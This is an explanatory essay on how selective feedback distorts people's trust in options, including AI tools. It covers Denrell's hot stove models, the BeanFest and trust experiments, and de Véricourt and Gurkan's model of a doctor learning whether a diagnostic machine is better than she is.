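In both cases, the error shrinks as the samples grow, because any average approaches the true mean. But a user who tries a tool three times or a firm that hires two people a year from a university may never gather a large enough sample. Denrell points out that such a firm could come to underrate the university's graduates without any prejudice or wishful thinking.

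### How most Bayesians can be too pessimistic when beliefs are right on average

Unlike the learner who takes a plain average, a Bayesian learner accounts for how little evidence she has. She starts with a prior, which is a belief about how good options of this kind tend to be, and revises it by the rules of probability, so a few results change her belief less than many would.

Denrell proved that the final beliefs of such learners, averaged over all learners, equal the mean of the prior. But Denrell also proved that most of them end up with a belief below that mean when payoffs and the prior are both normally distributed and learners sample more after a good start.

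A simpler case shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all AI tools are good and succeed on 75% of tasks, while the other half are bad and succeed on 25%. Each user knows these figures and gets one tool at random. She tries it once, then stops if it fails or tries it twice more if it succeeds.

| What the user sees | Share of users | Her belief that the tool is good |
|---|---|---|
| A failure, after which she stops | 50% | 25% |
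| A success, then two failures | 9% | 25% |
| A success, then one of each | 19% | 75% |
| Three successes | 22% | 96% |

About 59% of users think their tool is probably bad, although only half the tools are. The average probability that users give to their tool being bad is still exactly 50%, because the optimists, though fewer, hold stronger beliefs. Most pessimists have seen only one result, so their beliefs are moderate. Some optimists have seen three successes, which justifies being almost certain that their tool is good.

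Every user in this example reasons correctly. Of those who put the chance of a good tool at 25%, a quarter have one. But about 30% of people with good tools think their tool is probably bad, while 11% of people with bad tools think theirs is probably good. Bayesian reasoning keeps beliefs accurate on average, but it doesn't make errors equally common for good and bad tools.

Denrell's own simulations gave smaller majorities. He used the same sampling policy as before (two payoffs, then ten more or one more) and a prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The share of Bayesian learners who ended up with a negative belief was 53.4% with a payoff variance of 1 and 57.7% with a payoff variance of 5.

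### Whether it can be rational to stop

In *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011), Le Mens and Denrell proved that systematic errors can arise even when people process their information perfectly and know how they came by it. Earlier explanations based on skewed samples had usually assumed that people are naive: they don't realise their evidence is skewed, so they don't correct for it.

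The condition is that their search is "interested", meaning that they need good results while they learn. A product tester who tries ten tools for a magazine can give each the same number of tasks, because her only aim is to find out how good they are. Someone with a deadline needs the work done while she learns, so she has a reason to avoid whatever looks worse. Le Mens and Denrell suggest that interested search could explain behaviour, such as favouring one's own group or popular products, that others had attributed to faulty thinking or wishful motives.

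A rational person may stop experimenting before she is sure which option is best. In 1974, Michael Rothschild studied a seller who has to choose between several prices without knowing how customers will respond to each. This is a bandit problem, with prices in place of slot machines. Rothschild showed that even a seller who experiments in the best possible way may settle on a worse price and never find out.

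Suppose a user thinks a new AI tool's success rate is equally likely to be 80% or 40%, while her old method succeeds on 60% of tasks. She cares about future tasks, but values each one 10% less than the one before it. If the tool fails on its first two tasks, she should lower her estimate of the chance that its success rate is 80% from 50% to 10%.

The next task would then have a 44% chance of success with the tool and 60% with the old method, so trying the tool again lowers her immediate chance of success by 16 percentage points. A success would raise her belief that the tool is better to 18%. Even if somebody then told her which method was better, she would expect to gain about 36 points. But the chance of a success is only 44%, and the gain would come one task later, so it is worth about 14 points now (0.9 × 0.44 × 36). That is less than the 16 points she would give up, and another failure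 would leave her with even less reason to continue, so she should stop.

A tool that succeeds on 80% of tasks will fail on its first two 4% of the time, so at least 4% of perfectly rational users will give it up for good. A more patient user would try it more times, but as long as she values the future less than the present, a long enough run of failures would make her stop too.

So a person who gave up on a good tool may have reasoned well, and training her to reason better wouldn't necessarily change her decision. The loss is larger for an organisation than for her. If a thousand employees each try a good tool separately, at least 40 will rationally abandon it, even though their combined results would clearly show that it works.

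### What weakens the effect

The hot stove effect depends on people no longer getting evidence about an option once they have a low opinion of it. They still get that evidence if they can see the outcomes of options they didn't choose. For example, someone who has stopped using an AI tool but sees a colleague's results with it every day will keep learning about it. Denrell's 2007 model implies that people take more risks when they have information about forgone payoffs, and later experiments have tested this directly.

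Other people's experience is a poor substitute if it is selected too. In *A Carnegie perspective*, learners who consulted a second person's results after a disappointment returned to the risky option in 61 of 500 runs, compared with none when they relied only on their own experience. They returned because the other person no longer seemed especially pleased with the safe option, not because that person had shown them that the risky one was good.

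People also hear more from those who succeeded than from those who failed, which can make a risky option look better than it is. Online reviews can instead make a product look worse than it is. If only buyers write reviews, and shoppers avoid products with bad ones, a product that happens to get bad reviews early gets few new ones to correct its average. Denrell notes that bad reviews therefore last longer than good ones.

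People who are required to use a tool also keep getting evidence about it. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, people get to know things they would otherwise have avoided when their friends do those things or their bosses require them. An employee who has to use an AI tool for a month will see its successes whether or not she expected any. If her low opinion of the tool was right, she will also have to put up with its failures, so the requirement makes most sense when those failures would do little harm and the tool might be useful for years.

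Her first results do not decide how many more she sees, which is what matters. Denrell points out that Bayesian learners would not show the imbalance if they fixed their sample size in advance. A user could do the same without a boss by deciding beforehand to judge a tool only after ten tasks.

The effect is also weak when results vary little. In Denrell's illustration with the plain average, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 5 makes the bias five times as large, from −0.141 to −0.705. Without any variation there would be no bias, because the first result would be accurate. An AI tool that did 80% of the work on every task would never fall below the user's threshold of 60%. A tool that did all of the work on 80% of tasks and none on the rest would be just as useful on average, but a fifth of its users would stop using it after the first try.

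## What experiments show people learn from outcomes they choose to see

If low opinions last because evidence is missing, supplying that evidence should correct them. Psychologists have tested this by giving two groups the same task. One group sees results only for the options it chooses, while the other gets full feedback, which also shows what the rejected options would have brought.

### Learning which beans to eat

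Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had students play a computer game called BeanFest. On each turn a bean appears and the player decides whether to eat it. A good bean adds 10 units of energy, a bad one takes away 10, and every turn uses up one. The beans vary in shape and in number of speckles, but no simple rule separates good from bad. A player who refuses a bean never finds out whether it was good or bad.

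In the first experiment, 88 students played a game in which they saw 36 beans three times each and chose whether to eat each one. They could earn up to $5, depending on how much energy they had left. As the game went on, they ate fewer bad beans, while the share of good beans they ate hardly changed. They then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback, and got 77% of the bad beans right but only 61% of the good ones.

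The second experiment, with 208 students, tested whether players did better on bad beans because bad results make a stronger impression. Players now collected points, and when those in one group refused a bean, the screen showed what effect it would have had. Players without this information again did much better on bad beans than on good ones. Among those with full feedback, the difference disappeared, although they also saw plenty of bad results. Whether the instructions described the game as winning points or as avoiding losses made no difference.

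Players with full feedback and players with selective feedback judged the beans' values about equally accurately overall, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Those with selective feedback were more likely to mistake a good bean for a bad one than the reverse. A researcher who looked only at total accuracy would have concluded that selective feedback did no harm.

Encouraging players to take more chances reduced the imbalance. In another experiment, with 137 students, one group gained 10 points from a good bean and lost 2 from a bad one, while the other gained 2 and lost 10. The first group accepted 73% of the beans, compared with 63% for the second, and its judgments were much less lopsided. Of everything the researchers tried, only full feedback removed the imbalance completely.

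Fazio and colleagues also describe a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which two of them had helped train on the same beans. With feedback on every bean, it classified them all correctly. With feedback only on the beans it "ate", it still identified nearly all the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones. The program cannot fear bad beans, so missing evidence was enough to produce the imbalance.

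One form of pessimism persisted even with full feedback. The researchers showed players new beans that were equally similar to a known good bean and a known bad one. In the second experiment, players judged about 57% of these to be bad, and those with full feedback were no less wary than the others. The neural network showed no such bias once the researchers adjusted for what it had learned about the original beans. So even people who know the full record of one AI tool might be too suspicious of a new one that reminds them of a failure.

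### A false tip from another player

In the last BeanFest experiment, 75 students each began by reading a handwritten tip, supposedly from an earlier player who had done very well. Some tips recommended eating circular beans with few speckles, and others warned against them. A second note, supposedly from someone who had followed the tip, praised it. The tip was true for some students and false for others.

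Players with a false recommendation tried the beans and lost energy. By the beans' fourth appearance, these players were avoiding them as often as players who had received a truthful warning. But most players with a false warning avoided the beans through all 15 appearances, and at the end they were much worse at judging these beans than any other group. Among players for whom the beans were good, those who had eaten them more often judged them far more accurately (a correlation of 0.89).

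The warning had to be convincing to have this effect. In an earlier version, the researchers worded the tip more mildly and left out the second note, and the tip made no difference to the players as a whole. But about half of them followed it the first two times they could, and among these players false warnings again outlasted false recommendations.

### Trusting strangers

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) made a similar comparison with people instead of beans. According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, they gave 120 participants €7.50 each for a trust game. The participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one. They underestimated how many would honour their trust, even when the researchers paid them for accurate estimates.

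Some participants learned how every stranger would have behaved, including those they had not trusted. Others learned this only about the strangers they had trusted, and a third group received no feedback. Participants who received feedback on every stranger were less cynical than the other two groups.

The partial feedback did less than one might expect, since anyone who trusts a few strangers and finds most of them honest has some reason to think better of strangers. Perhaps this is because people credit their own judgment. Suppose a player thinks only half of all strangers are trustworthy, when 80% are. She trusts the half with honest faces, and 80% of those honour her trust. This needn't surprise her, because she believes she chose them well, and she can go on believing that most of the others would have cheated her.

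Her low opinion of strangers and her high opinion of her own judgment then each keep the other from being corrected. She could learn that the faces made no difference only by seeing how the people she turned away would have acted.

Denrell's web page *Hot Stove Effect* cites this experiment as evidence that false distrust persists because people avoid those they distrust. It is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence about where the distrust came from, since the participants may have had it before the experiment. BeanFest provides better evidence on that question because nobody had an opinion of the beans before the game.

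### A rule that never seems to fail

A person can also get stuck with a rule that is right every time she uses it. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied what they call learning traps, false beliefs that persist despite extensive experience.

Participants met cartoon bees and decided whether to approach each one. A friendly bee earned them one point and a dangerous one cost them three. The bees varied in four features, and a particular combination of two of them marked the dangerous ones. For example, a bee might be dangerous only if it had two legs and single wings. After losing points to a few such bees, a player might decide that all two-legged bees are dangerous:

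| | Single wings | Double wings |
|---|---|---|
| Two legs | Dangerous, and she avoids it | Friendly, but she avoids it |
| More than two legs | Friendly, and she approaches it | Friendly, and she approaches it |

If the four kinds are equally common, she earns two points from every four bees when she could earn three. But she never loses a point, so she gets no sign that her rule is too broad.

Only about 20% of participants learned the correct rule, while about 45% settled on a rule that used just one of the two features. Participants who settled on a one-feature rule were typically convinced that they had mastered the task. With full feedback, people attended to both features and were less likely to settle on a one-feature rule.

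The same kind of bee always brings the same result, so bad luck plays no part here, unlike in the models of the hot stove effect. Approaching a single two-legged bee with double wings would expose the mistake. But if the player is 90% sure that the bee is dangerous, she expects to lose 2.6 points by approaching it. In return, she gets a 10% chance of discovering a friendly kind of bee and earning a point from each one she meets later. The test raises her expected score only if she expects to meet more than 26 more bees of that kind.

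A learner must also notice that there is something to test. Someone who has stopped looking at a bee's wings notices only that it has two legs, like the bees that hurt her. Rich and Gureckis tried several ways to prevent this trap, such as giving individual bees distinctive features and making the results less predictable, but people still fell into it. Adults are able to explore, however. Liquin and Gopnik, psychologists who compared exploration in children and adults, cite several earlier studies in which adults explored when it made sense and chose informative tests.

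### What people remember about outcomes they never saw

An employer who rejects an applicant might later ignore that case because she never saw the result. Or she might remember it as a failure because she expected one, which is called constructivist coding.

Henriksson, Elwin and Juslin tested what people store in memory when they don't see an outcome, in three experiments reported in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010). They used an established model in which people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. The model's predictions depend on what people have stored for the cases without feedback, so the researchers could check which assumption about this best fitted people's judgments. In some conditions, whether participants saw an outcome depended on their decision. In others, it depended on the outcome itself, as when customers write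 only to complain. The results supported constructivist coding, in which people store an unseen outcome as the one they thought most likely.

This would make a low opinion harder to change. Take an employer who hires three graduates of one university, only one of whom does well, and then rejects the next seventeen. If she leaves the rejected graduates out, she remembers one success in three. If she stores each of them as a failure, she remembers one success in twenty. If she then hires another graduate who does well, her estimate rises from 33% to 50% in the first case, but only from 5% to about 10% in the second. In the hot stove models, her opinion would stop changing once she stopped hiring. If she stores rejections as failures, it keeps falling without any new evidence.

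Imagining the outcomes one didn't see isn't always harmful, and it may help explain why selective feedback did not impair performance in *Constructivist Coding*, the experiment by Elwin and colleagues. If an employer's standards are sound, most of the people she rejects would have done badly, as she imagines. If she left them out, she would remember few weak applicants to compare new ones with. Her imagined outcomes mislead her mainly when her standards were already wrong.

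The experiments also give some support to the conjecture in *Why don't they learn* that managers count their rejections as correct decisions, but they do not prove it, because a manager may have months to wonder about a promising applicant she turned down.

### Two different estimates of the base rate

The two accounts make opposite predictions about the base rate. Suppose a share p of all cases are good, and a judge accepts a share s of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones. If she leaves out the rejected cases, her estimate of the base rate is her hit rate, ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

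If she stores every rejected case as a failure, the only successes she remembers are the good cases she accepted. Out of N cases there are psN of these, but she now divides them by all N cases instead of only those she accepted:

estimate = ps

This second estimate can never be higher than p, because s is at most 1. The first is higher than p whenever s is greater than f, which is true of any judge with some skill. A skilled judge who leaves out the unseen cases will therefore overestimate how common good cases are. If she counts the unseen cases as failures, she will underestimate how common good cases are, unless she accepts every good case.

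The employer with a lenient and a strict cut-off shows how large the difference can be. She has 100 applicants, half of them good.

| | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| She hires | 40 good, 20 bad | 15 good, 3 bad |
| Her estimate if she leaves out the rejected | 67% | 83% |
| Her estimate if she counts the rejected as failures | 40% | 15% |
| Her estimate with full feedback | 50% | 50% |

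The two estimates move further apart as she becomes stricter. If she leaves out the applicants she rejected, she will think the applicants are excellent and may relax her standards. If she counts them as failures, she will think good applicants are rare and may become stricter still, which would lower her estimate again.

Participants in Elwin and colleagues' experiment underestimated the base rate, as expected if people fill in the outcomes they don't see. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth found that people who get feedback only after saying yes tend to say yes less often, which filling in unseen outcomes would also help explain.

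Another study, *Living and Learning*, used a recruitment task in two experiments. The results suggest that people's beliefs follow the cases they have experienced, and that people cannot adjust for how those cases were selected, even when they selected the cases themselves. This fits either account, depending on whether imagined outcomes count as experience. In both accounts, people don't correct for the selection.

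The formula for the second estimate assumes that the judge expects every rejected case to turn out badly, but judges don't always expect this. An employer with a single vacancy may reject fifty people who each have a 70% chance of doing well. If she stores the most likely outcome for each, she will remember fifty successes, although only about 35 would have done well. If each had a 30% chance, she would remember no successes, although about 15 would have done well. Even accurate expectations can therefore produce a wrong base rate when people store the most likely outcome as if it were certain.

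### What carries over to AI advice

BeanFest players saw the result as soon as they ate a bean, and the same bean always had the same effect. The results of AI advice often come late and are ambiguous. This probably makes mistakes harder to correct, even for people who follow the advice and see what happens. But people outside the laboratory can talk to colleagues and read reviews, which these players could not do.

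The experiment with the false tip is the closest to real advice. It suggests that people will notice sooner when an AI wrongly recommends acting than when it wrongly recommends holding back. An employer could therefore come to trust a hiring tool that is much too strict. The comparison is imperfect because the players received one tip from a person, while an AI makes a new recommendation about every case.

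An AI's recommendations may also affect how people fill in the outcomes they don't see. In the experiments on constructivist coding, people relied on what they thought most likely. An AI's recommendation gives them an expectation they could use instead. For example, suppose a doctor's software issues 100 warnings, 30 of them correct. If she orders biopsies for 50 of the patients and finds disease in 20, she doesn't know that 10 of the patients she didn't biopsy also have it.

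| How she treats the 50 cases without a biopsy | Her estimate of how often a warning is right |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 40% |
| Counts them as false alarms, trusting her own doubts | 20% |
| Counts them as true warnings, trusting the software | 70% |
| Learns what was wrong with each patient | 30% |

A doctor who believed the software might, for example, count a case as a true warning even though the patient refused the biopsy. With the same visible results, her estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on whose expectation she remembers. A person who accepts a chatbot's summary without reading the original could also remember the summary as accurate because the chatbot presented it that way.

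This last step is an inference from experiments in which participants received no case-by-case advice. The inference would be wrong if people remembered what the AI recommended separately from what they knew to be true. They might do this for a warning about a patient, which is memorable, but not for the hundredth summary of the month.

### How little researchers have tested directly

Most experiments on AI advice cannot show what people learn from outcomes they choose to see, because participants never find out whether the advice was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Lai and colleagues of 124 studies of how people make decisions with AI. Only 6 of these studies (5%) gave participants outcome feedback.

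Berger and colleagues also re-examined 74 studies from a meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The typical study lasted one session, had about 30 trials and gave no outcome feedback. Ten had conditions with outcome feedback, but only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed over time. None of the 74 experimentally compared people who got feedback with people who didn't.

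The researchers could still compare results across studies. They measured, in standard deviations, how much better or worse the human-AI team did than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams did slightly worse than the better partner in studies without feedback (−0.17) and slightly better in studies with it (+0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice. Teams with explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better partner (−0.31), while those with both tended to do better (+0.30).

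A plausible reading is that explanations make advice more persuasive, and that people need feedback to learn when to accept it. But only 24 of the measured effects came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, while 148 came from conditions with explanations alone. The studies also differed in many other ways. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn.

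Three studies had data on individual trials, which made it possible to follow people as they learned. Over time, participants came to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. This fits the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which people who never learned the right answers did not favour a helpful language model over an unhelpful one.

All of these comparisons are between full feedback and no feedback, not selective feedback. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also leaves the effect of selective feedback open. In its experiment, an AI advised participants whether to answer "Over 21" or "Under 21" about an image, and the participants got no explicit feedback. The paper proposes that future experiments give feedback on the true answer, on the AI's accuracy, or on both the AI and the participant's own first judgment.

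A direct test would give everyone the same AI advice and vary only which outcomes they see afterwards. One group would see every outcome, another only the outcomes of advice they followed, and a third none. The researchers would then ask participants how often the AI had been right. In the doctor example, an answer near 40% would suggest that people leave out unseen cases, while 20% or 70% would suggest that they fill them in. Older research on automation may already include such a test. Berger and colleagues note that broader searches, including studies from before 2018, would better represent that field.

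## Supervising a machine when only action reveals whether it was right

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (Management Science, online 2023, in print January 2026), De Véricourt and Gurkan use a mathematical model to show how selective feedback would affect an unusually careful supervisor. The supervisor could be a doctor who reads scans alongside a machine and decides whether to order biopsies. She revises her opinion of the machine by the rules of probability and wants only what is best for each patient, but she may never find out whether the machine is better than she is.

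### A doctor who learns only from biopsies

Each patient has the disease with probability p, the base rate. The doctor and the machine each read the scan as positive or negative, and two numbers describe the accuracy of each. Sensitivity (α) is the share of ill patients whose scans get a positive reading, and specificity (β) is the share of healthy patients whose scans get a negative one.

The doctor knows her own accuracy. The machine is one of two types, one better than her and one worse. She knows this and how accurate each type is, but not which type she has. Her belief, b, is the probability she assigns to having the better type.

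For each patient, she works out the probability of disease from the base rate, the two readings and her belief about the machine. She orders a biopsy if this probability is at least r, her threshold for acting. She never orders one just to test the machine. This assumption is fair in medicine, where direct exploration is highly problematic, as *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) notes.

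After each biopsy, the doctor revises the odds that she has the better machine:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reading from the better machine / chance of it from the worse one)

Both probabilities are conditional on the patient's true condition. If the doctor orders no biopsy, her belief stays the same, which is how the model represents verification bias.

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 for the better machine, 0.7 for the worse one and 0.8 for the doctor. A correct reading multiplies her odds that she has the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or one third. It takes between four and five correct readings to make up for one mistake.

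### Follow, combine or overrule

When the two readings agree, the doctor does what they suggest. When they disagree, her decision depends on her belief, and de Véricourt and Gurkan derive two cut-offs for it. If b is at or below b⁻, she orders a biopsy when only her own reading is positive. If b is at or above b⁺, she orders one when only the machine's is. With H for the doctor, B for the better machine and W for the worse one, the cut-offs are:

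b⁻ = [x(1 − αW) − βW] / [x(αB − αW) + βB − βW]

b⁺ = [(1 − βW) − yαW] / [y(αB − αW) + βB − βW]

Here x = c × αH/(1 − βH) and y = c × (1 − αH)/βH. The factor c is the odds of disease before anyone reads the scan, p/(1 − p), divided by the odds at which she acts, r/(1 − r).

The table shows what this means in the example if 10% of patients are ill.

| Her threshold r | She goes by her own reading | She combines the readings | She follows the machine |
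|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Belief below 15% | 15% to 78%: biopsy if either is positive | Belief above 78% |
| 10% | Belief below 50% | Never, except at exactly 50% | Belief above 50% |
| 15% | Belief below 8% | 8% to 82%: biopsy only if both are positive | Belief above 82% |

If she thinks she is equally likely to have either machine, its average accuracy is the same as hers. A positive reading from one and a negative reading from the other then cancel out, and the probability of disease returns to 10%. That is enough for a biopsy if her threshold is 7%, but not if it is 15%.

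The model assumes that a doctor would follow the machine whenever they disagreed if she knew it was the better one, and would ignore it if she knew it was the worse one. In the example, this restricts r to between about 6% and 16%. The model therefore doesn't cover a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever she or the machine has the slightest suspicion.

### Ignoring the machine teaches her more than following it

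If the doctor follows her own reading, she orders biopsies for the patients whose scans she finds suspicious. The machine will have read some of those scans as positive and others as negative, so the biopsies test both kinds of reading. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that her belief about the machine then converges to the truth in the long run, whatever the base rate.

This depends on her mistakes being unrelated to the machine's among patients with the same condition. If the machine had been trained on doctors' readings, it might make mistakes on the same scans as she does, and the patients she picked would no longer be a fair test of it.

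If she follows the machine instead, she orders biopsies only for patients whose scans it read as positive. She never tests a negative reading. With a base rate of 10%, this is what happens for every 100 patients:

| | Better machine | Worse machine | Effect of each case on her odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, and the machine reads the scan as positive | 9 | 7 | × 1.29 |
| Healthy, but the machine reads it as positive | 9 | 27 | × 0.33 |
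| The machine reads it as negative, so no biopsy | 82 | 66 | None |

Half of the better machine's positive readings are false alarms, because healthy patients far outnumber ill ones. Each false alarm counts heavily against the machine. The 81 healthy patients it correctly cleared would restore its reputation, but the doctor never confirms that they were healthy.

The proofs track the logarithm of her odds, so that each case adds or subtracts a fixed amount. When she follows the better machine, the average change per patient is:

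pαB ln(αB/αW) + (1 − p)(1 − βB) ln[(1 − βB)/(1 − βW)]

At a base rate of 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.099, or −0.076. Her odds typically fall by about 7% with each patient, even though the machine is better than she is.

The average change becomes positive as the disease gets more common. It is zero at a base rate of:

pB = (1 − βB) ln[(1 − βW)/(1 − βB)] / {αB ln(αB/αW) + (1 − βB) ln[(1 − βW)/(1 − βB)]}

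In the example, pB is 0.110/(0.226 + 0.110), or about 0.33. If she has the worse machine, αW and 1 − βW replace αB and 1 − βB, respectively, outside the logarithms. The change is then zero at pW = 0.330/(0.176 + 0.330), or about 0.65. Above that base rate, a doctor who follows the worse machine will on average think more highly of it with each patient.

Neither formula contains the doctor's accuracy or her threshold for acting, so a hospital could not avoid the problem by hiring somewhat better doctors if they were still less accurate than one machine and more accurate than the other. A better machine would help more. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, pB would be about 9%, but most people who go for routine screening have a much lower chance of disease than that.

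### Where her belief ends up

The theorems combine what happens when she follows the machine with what happens when she ignores it. With the numbers in the example, they give:

| Base rate | If she has the better machine | If she has the worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | Her belief swings forever | She learns the truth |
| 33% to 65% | She learns the truth | She learns the truth |
| Above 65% | She learns the truth | She may learn the truth or come to trust it for good |

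The range in which she combines the readings does not affect these outcomes. Her belief always leaves that range eventually, and the outcomes depend on what happens on either side of it.

With p = r = 0.1 and the better machine, she relies on herself while her belief is below 50%. She then tests the machine fairly, and her belief in it rises by 0.030 per patient on the logarithmic scale. Once her belief passes 50%, she follows the machine and sees a larger share of its false alarms than of its successes. Her belief then falls by 0.076 per patient, and she soon goes back to relying on herself.

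In the long run, the ups and downs must balance, so she follows the machine 0.030/(0.030 + 0.076) of the time, or about 28%. She relies on her own reading for the other 72% of patients. She makes the right decision for about 83% of patients, compared with 90% if she always followed the machine.

The doctor in this example overrules a better machine year after year, though she has nothing against it. Researchers call reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion," and many attribute it to mistrust. According to ESMT Berlin's press release, the model shows that systematic overruling can also come from the conditions in which a person works.

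In the model, a doctor who always went by her own reading, and compared the machine's readings with her biopsy results, would learn which machine she had. This is close to the opposite of the press release's claim that consistent overruling can reinforce the biased learning. Her opinion of the machine swings because she starts to follow it when her opinion improves. However, to learn this way she would have to keep checking the machine's readings without acting on them, which few people would bother to do for years.

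At p = r = 0.7, the danger is the worse machine. For every 100 patients, it reads 58 scans as positive and is right about 49 of them, or 84%, mostly because so many patients are ill. It clears the other 42, and nobody finds out that 21 of them are ill. The better machine would have missed only 7 ill patients.

Her belief now moves away from 50% in both directions. If she follows the worse machine, her opinion of it rises by 0.024 per patient on average. If she relies on herself, it falls by 0.095. Where she ends up depends on luck. A few early false alarms would lead her to ignore the machine and then learn that it is worse than she is, while a run of correct alarms could lead her to trust it for good. Once she is 99% sure that the machine is better than she is, there is at least a three in four chance that she will follow it forever.

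This is the reverse of the hot stove effect. The machine keeps reading scans even when the doctor ignores it, so she will correct her opinion of it if it is too low, but may not if it is too high.

### A doctor who mistrusts the machine

In one of the two kinds of mistrust that De Véricourt and Gurkan study, a doctor gives her own reading more weight than it deserves when she decides about a patient, but still judges the machine's record fairly. This changes how sure of the machine she has to be before she follows it. It doesn't change pB or pW, or where her belief ends up, provided that her decisions still depend on her belief.

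She might also give the machine's mistakes more weight than she should. In the model, she multiplies each mistake's weight by a number µ greater than 1. If µ is 2, a mistake that should divide her odds by 3 divides them by 9, as if the machine had made it twice.

With the better machine and a base rate of 10%, a doctor whose mistrust µ is up to about 2.06 still switches forever between relying on the machine and relying on her own readings. Above that, she loses faith in the machine even while she relies on her own readings and tests it fairly, and she becomes permanently and wrongly certain that it is worse than she is.

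But some mistrust can help her. At a base rate of 70%, a µ of 1.25 is enough to stop her from trusting the worse machine permanently, and she will still recognise the better one if her µ is no more than about 2.06. So a doctor who counts each mistake one and a half times would learn the truth about either machine, whereas one who weighs mistakes correctly might not. The extra weight happens to make up for the missed cases she never sees.

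Mistrust is still not a sensible policy in general. At a base rate of 10%, it doesn't help her recognise the better machine, and she would have to know which situation she was in before she could choose how suspicious to be.

### What she could learn from negative readings

The doctor in the model reasons carefully, except that she draws no conclusion about the machine when she follows its negative reading and orders no biopsy. But how often the machine reads scans as positive is evidence of which machine it is. At a base rate of 10%, the better machine reads 18 scans in 100 as positive, and the worse one reads 34. After a few hundred patients, she could probably tell which one she has by counting positive readings, without any biopsies.

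The online appendix to *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* proves that if the doctor also draws the proper conclusions from patients who get no biopsy, her belief always settles on the truth, at any base rate and with either machine.

The appendix gives no numbers for this, but it is easy to add the alarms to the example. The following calculation is therefore not de Véricourt and Gurkan's own. A negative reading has an 82% chance of occurring with the better machine and a 66% chance with the worse one. It should therefore multiply her odds by 0.82/0.66, or 1.24, which adds 0.217 to their logarithm. If she follows the better machine, 82% of patients get a negative reading, so the average change per patient becomes:

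−0.076 + 0.82 × 0.217 = +0.102

Her opinion of the better machine now rises while she follows it, so she has no reason to go back to relying on herself. If she ordered a biopsy for every patient, the average change would be +0.116, only slightly more. Counting negative readings gives her most of the evidence that full feedback would.

The same correction works for the worse machine at a base rate of 70%. That machine classifies 42 scans in 100 as negative, compared with 34 for the better one, so each negative result should count against it. The average change when she follows it falls from +0.024 to −0.064, and her trust no longer reinforces itself.

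The appendix also covers a doctor who gives cases without a biopsy only part of their proper weight. In the example with the better machine and a base rate of 10%, she still learns the truth if she gives those cases more than about 43% of that weight.

In the model, she fails to learn because she treats cases without a biopsy as uninformative. The missing biopsies alone would not stop her from learning. How much the theorems matter in practice depends on whether real people treat such cases this way and whether they know enough to do better.

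Doctors may well ignore the cases where they get no feedback, because a scan that the machine reads as negative gives a busy doctor little to notice. A doctor may also fill in the outcomes she expected, which is called constructivist coding. If she trusts the machine, she would count every negative reading as correct. At a base rate of 10%, this would do no harm, because almost all patients with negative readings are healthy, and she would still learn the truth about either machine. At 70%, she would credit the worse machine with 42 correct negative readings per 100 patients when only 21 were correct, and her trust in it would grow about five times as fast.

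A real doctor would also know less than the one in the model. To judge a machine by its number of alarms, she needs to know how many patients are ill. The worse machine raises 34 alarms per 100 scans when 10% of patients are ill, but the better machine raises just as many when 30% are. She could still tell the two cases apart with biopsies, since 27 of the 34 patients would turn out to be ill with the better machine and only 7 with the worse one. This is harder if she doesn't know how accurate either machine is supposed to be, as is normal with new software.

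### Whether to adopt or reject the machine

According to the abstract of *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, the findings suggest guidelines for when to adopt or reject a machine completely. One rule follows directly from the theorems. If the doctor does not mistrust the machine, only the better machine can leave her undecided forever, because her belief about the worse one always settles. So if she has hesitated for a very long time, she should adopt the machine.

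A doctor's continued indecision is evidence that she has the better machine, though how long it must last depends on the case. In the example with a base rate of 10%, a doctor with the worse machine would typically go from a belief of 50% to one of 1% in a little over a hundred patients. If she were still undecided after 500, she would very probably have the better machine. The doctor in the model never uses this evidence.

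A settled belief against the machine is also reliable in the model, because a doctor never settles on that belief when the machine is the better one. Lasting trust is reliable only if the base rate is no higher than pW. Where most cases call for action, a hospital should therefore be more suspicious of a doctor's firm trust in a machine than of her firm rejection of it.

These rules fail if the doctor exaggerates the machine's mistakes, because she may then permanently reject the better machine. They also assume that she keeps recording its readings while she overrules it, instead of switching it off after a bad week.

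In ESMT Berlin's press release, Gurkan advises finding ways of "complete learning with the machines constantly, not just selectively". This is good advice, but in the high-stakes decisions he studies, complete learning would mean biopsies for patients who seem healthy, and counting alarms is much easier.

### When the expert and the machine have to agree

In the case described so far, the doctor should either follow the machine or ignore it. De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a machine that is worth combining with her own judgment whichever of two types it is, though she has to learn which type she has. One type flags more patients, both ill and healthy. With this type, she should order a biopsy only if both her reading and the machine's are positive. The other type flags fewer patients, so she should order a biopsy if either reading is positive.

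If the doctor has the machine that raises the alarm readily, she always finds out. If she has the cautious one, she may come to believe that it raises the alarm too readily, and below a certain base rate of disease she is sure to. She then orders biopsies only when she and the machine both suspect disease, so every biopsy follows a positive reading. A positive reading, right or wrong, is more likely to come from a machine that raises the alarm readily, so each biopsy strengthens her mistaken belief. Meanwhile, she sends home patients whose disease she had spotted herself, because the machine read their scans as negative.

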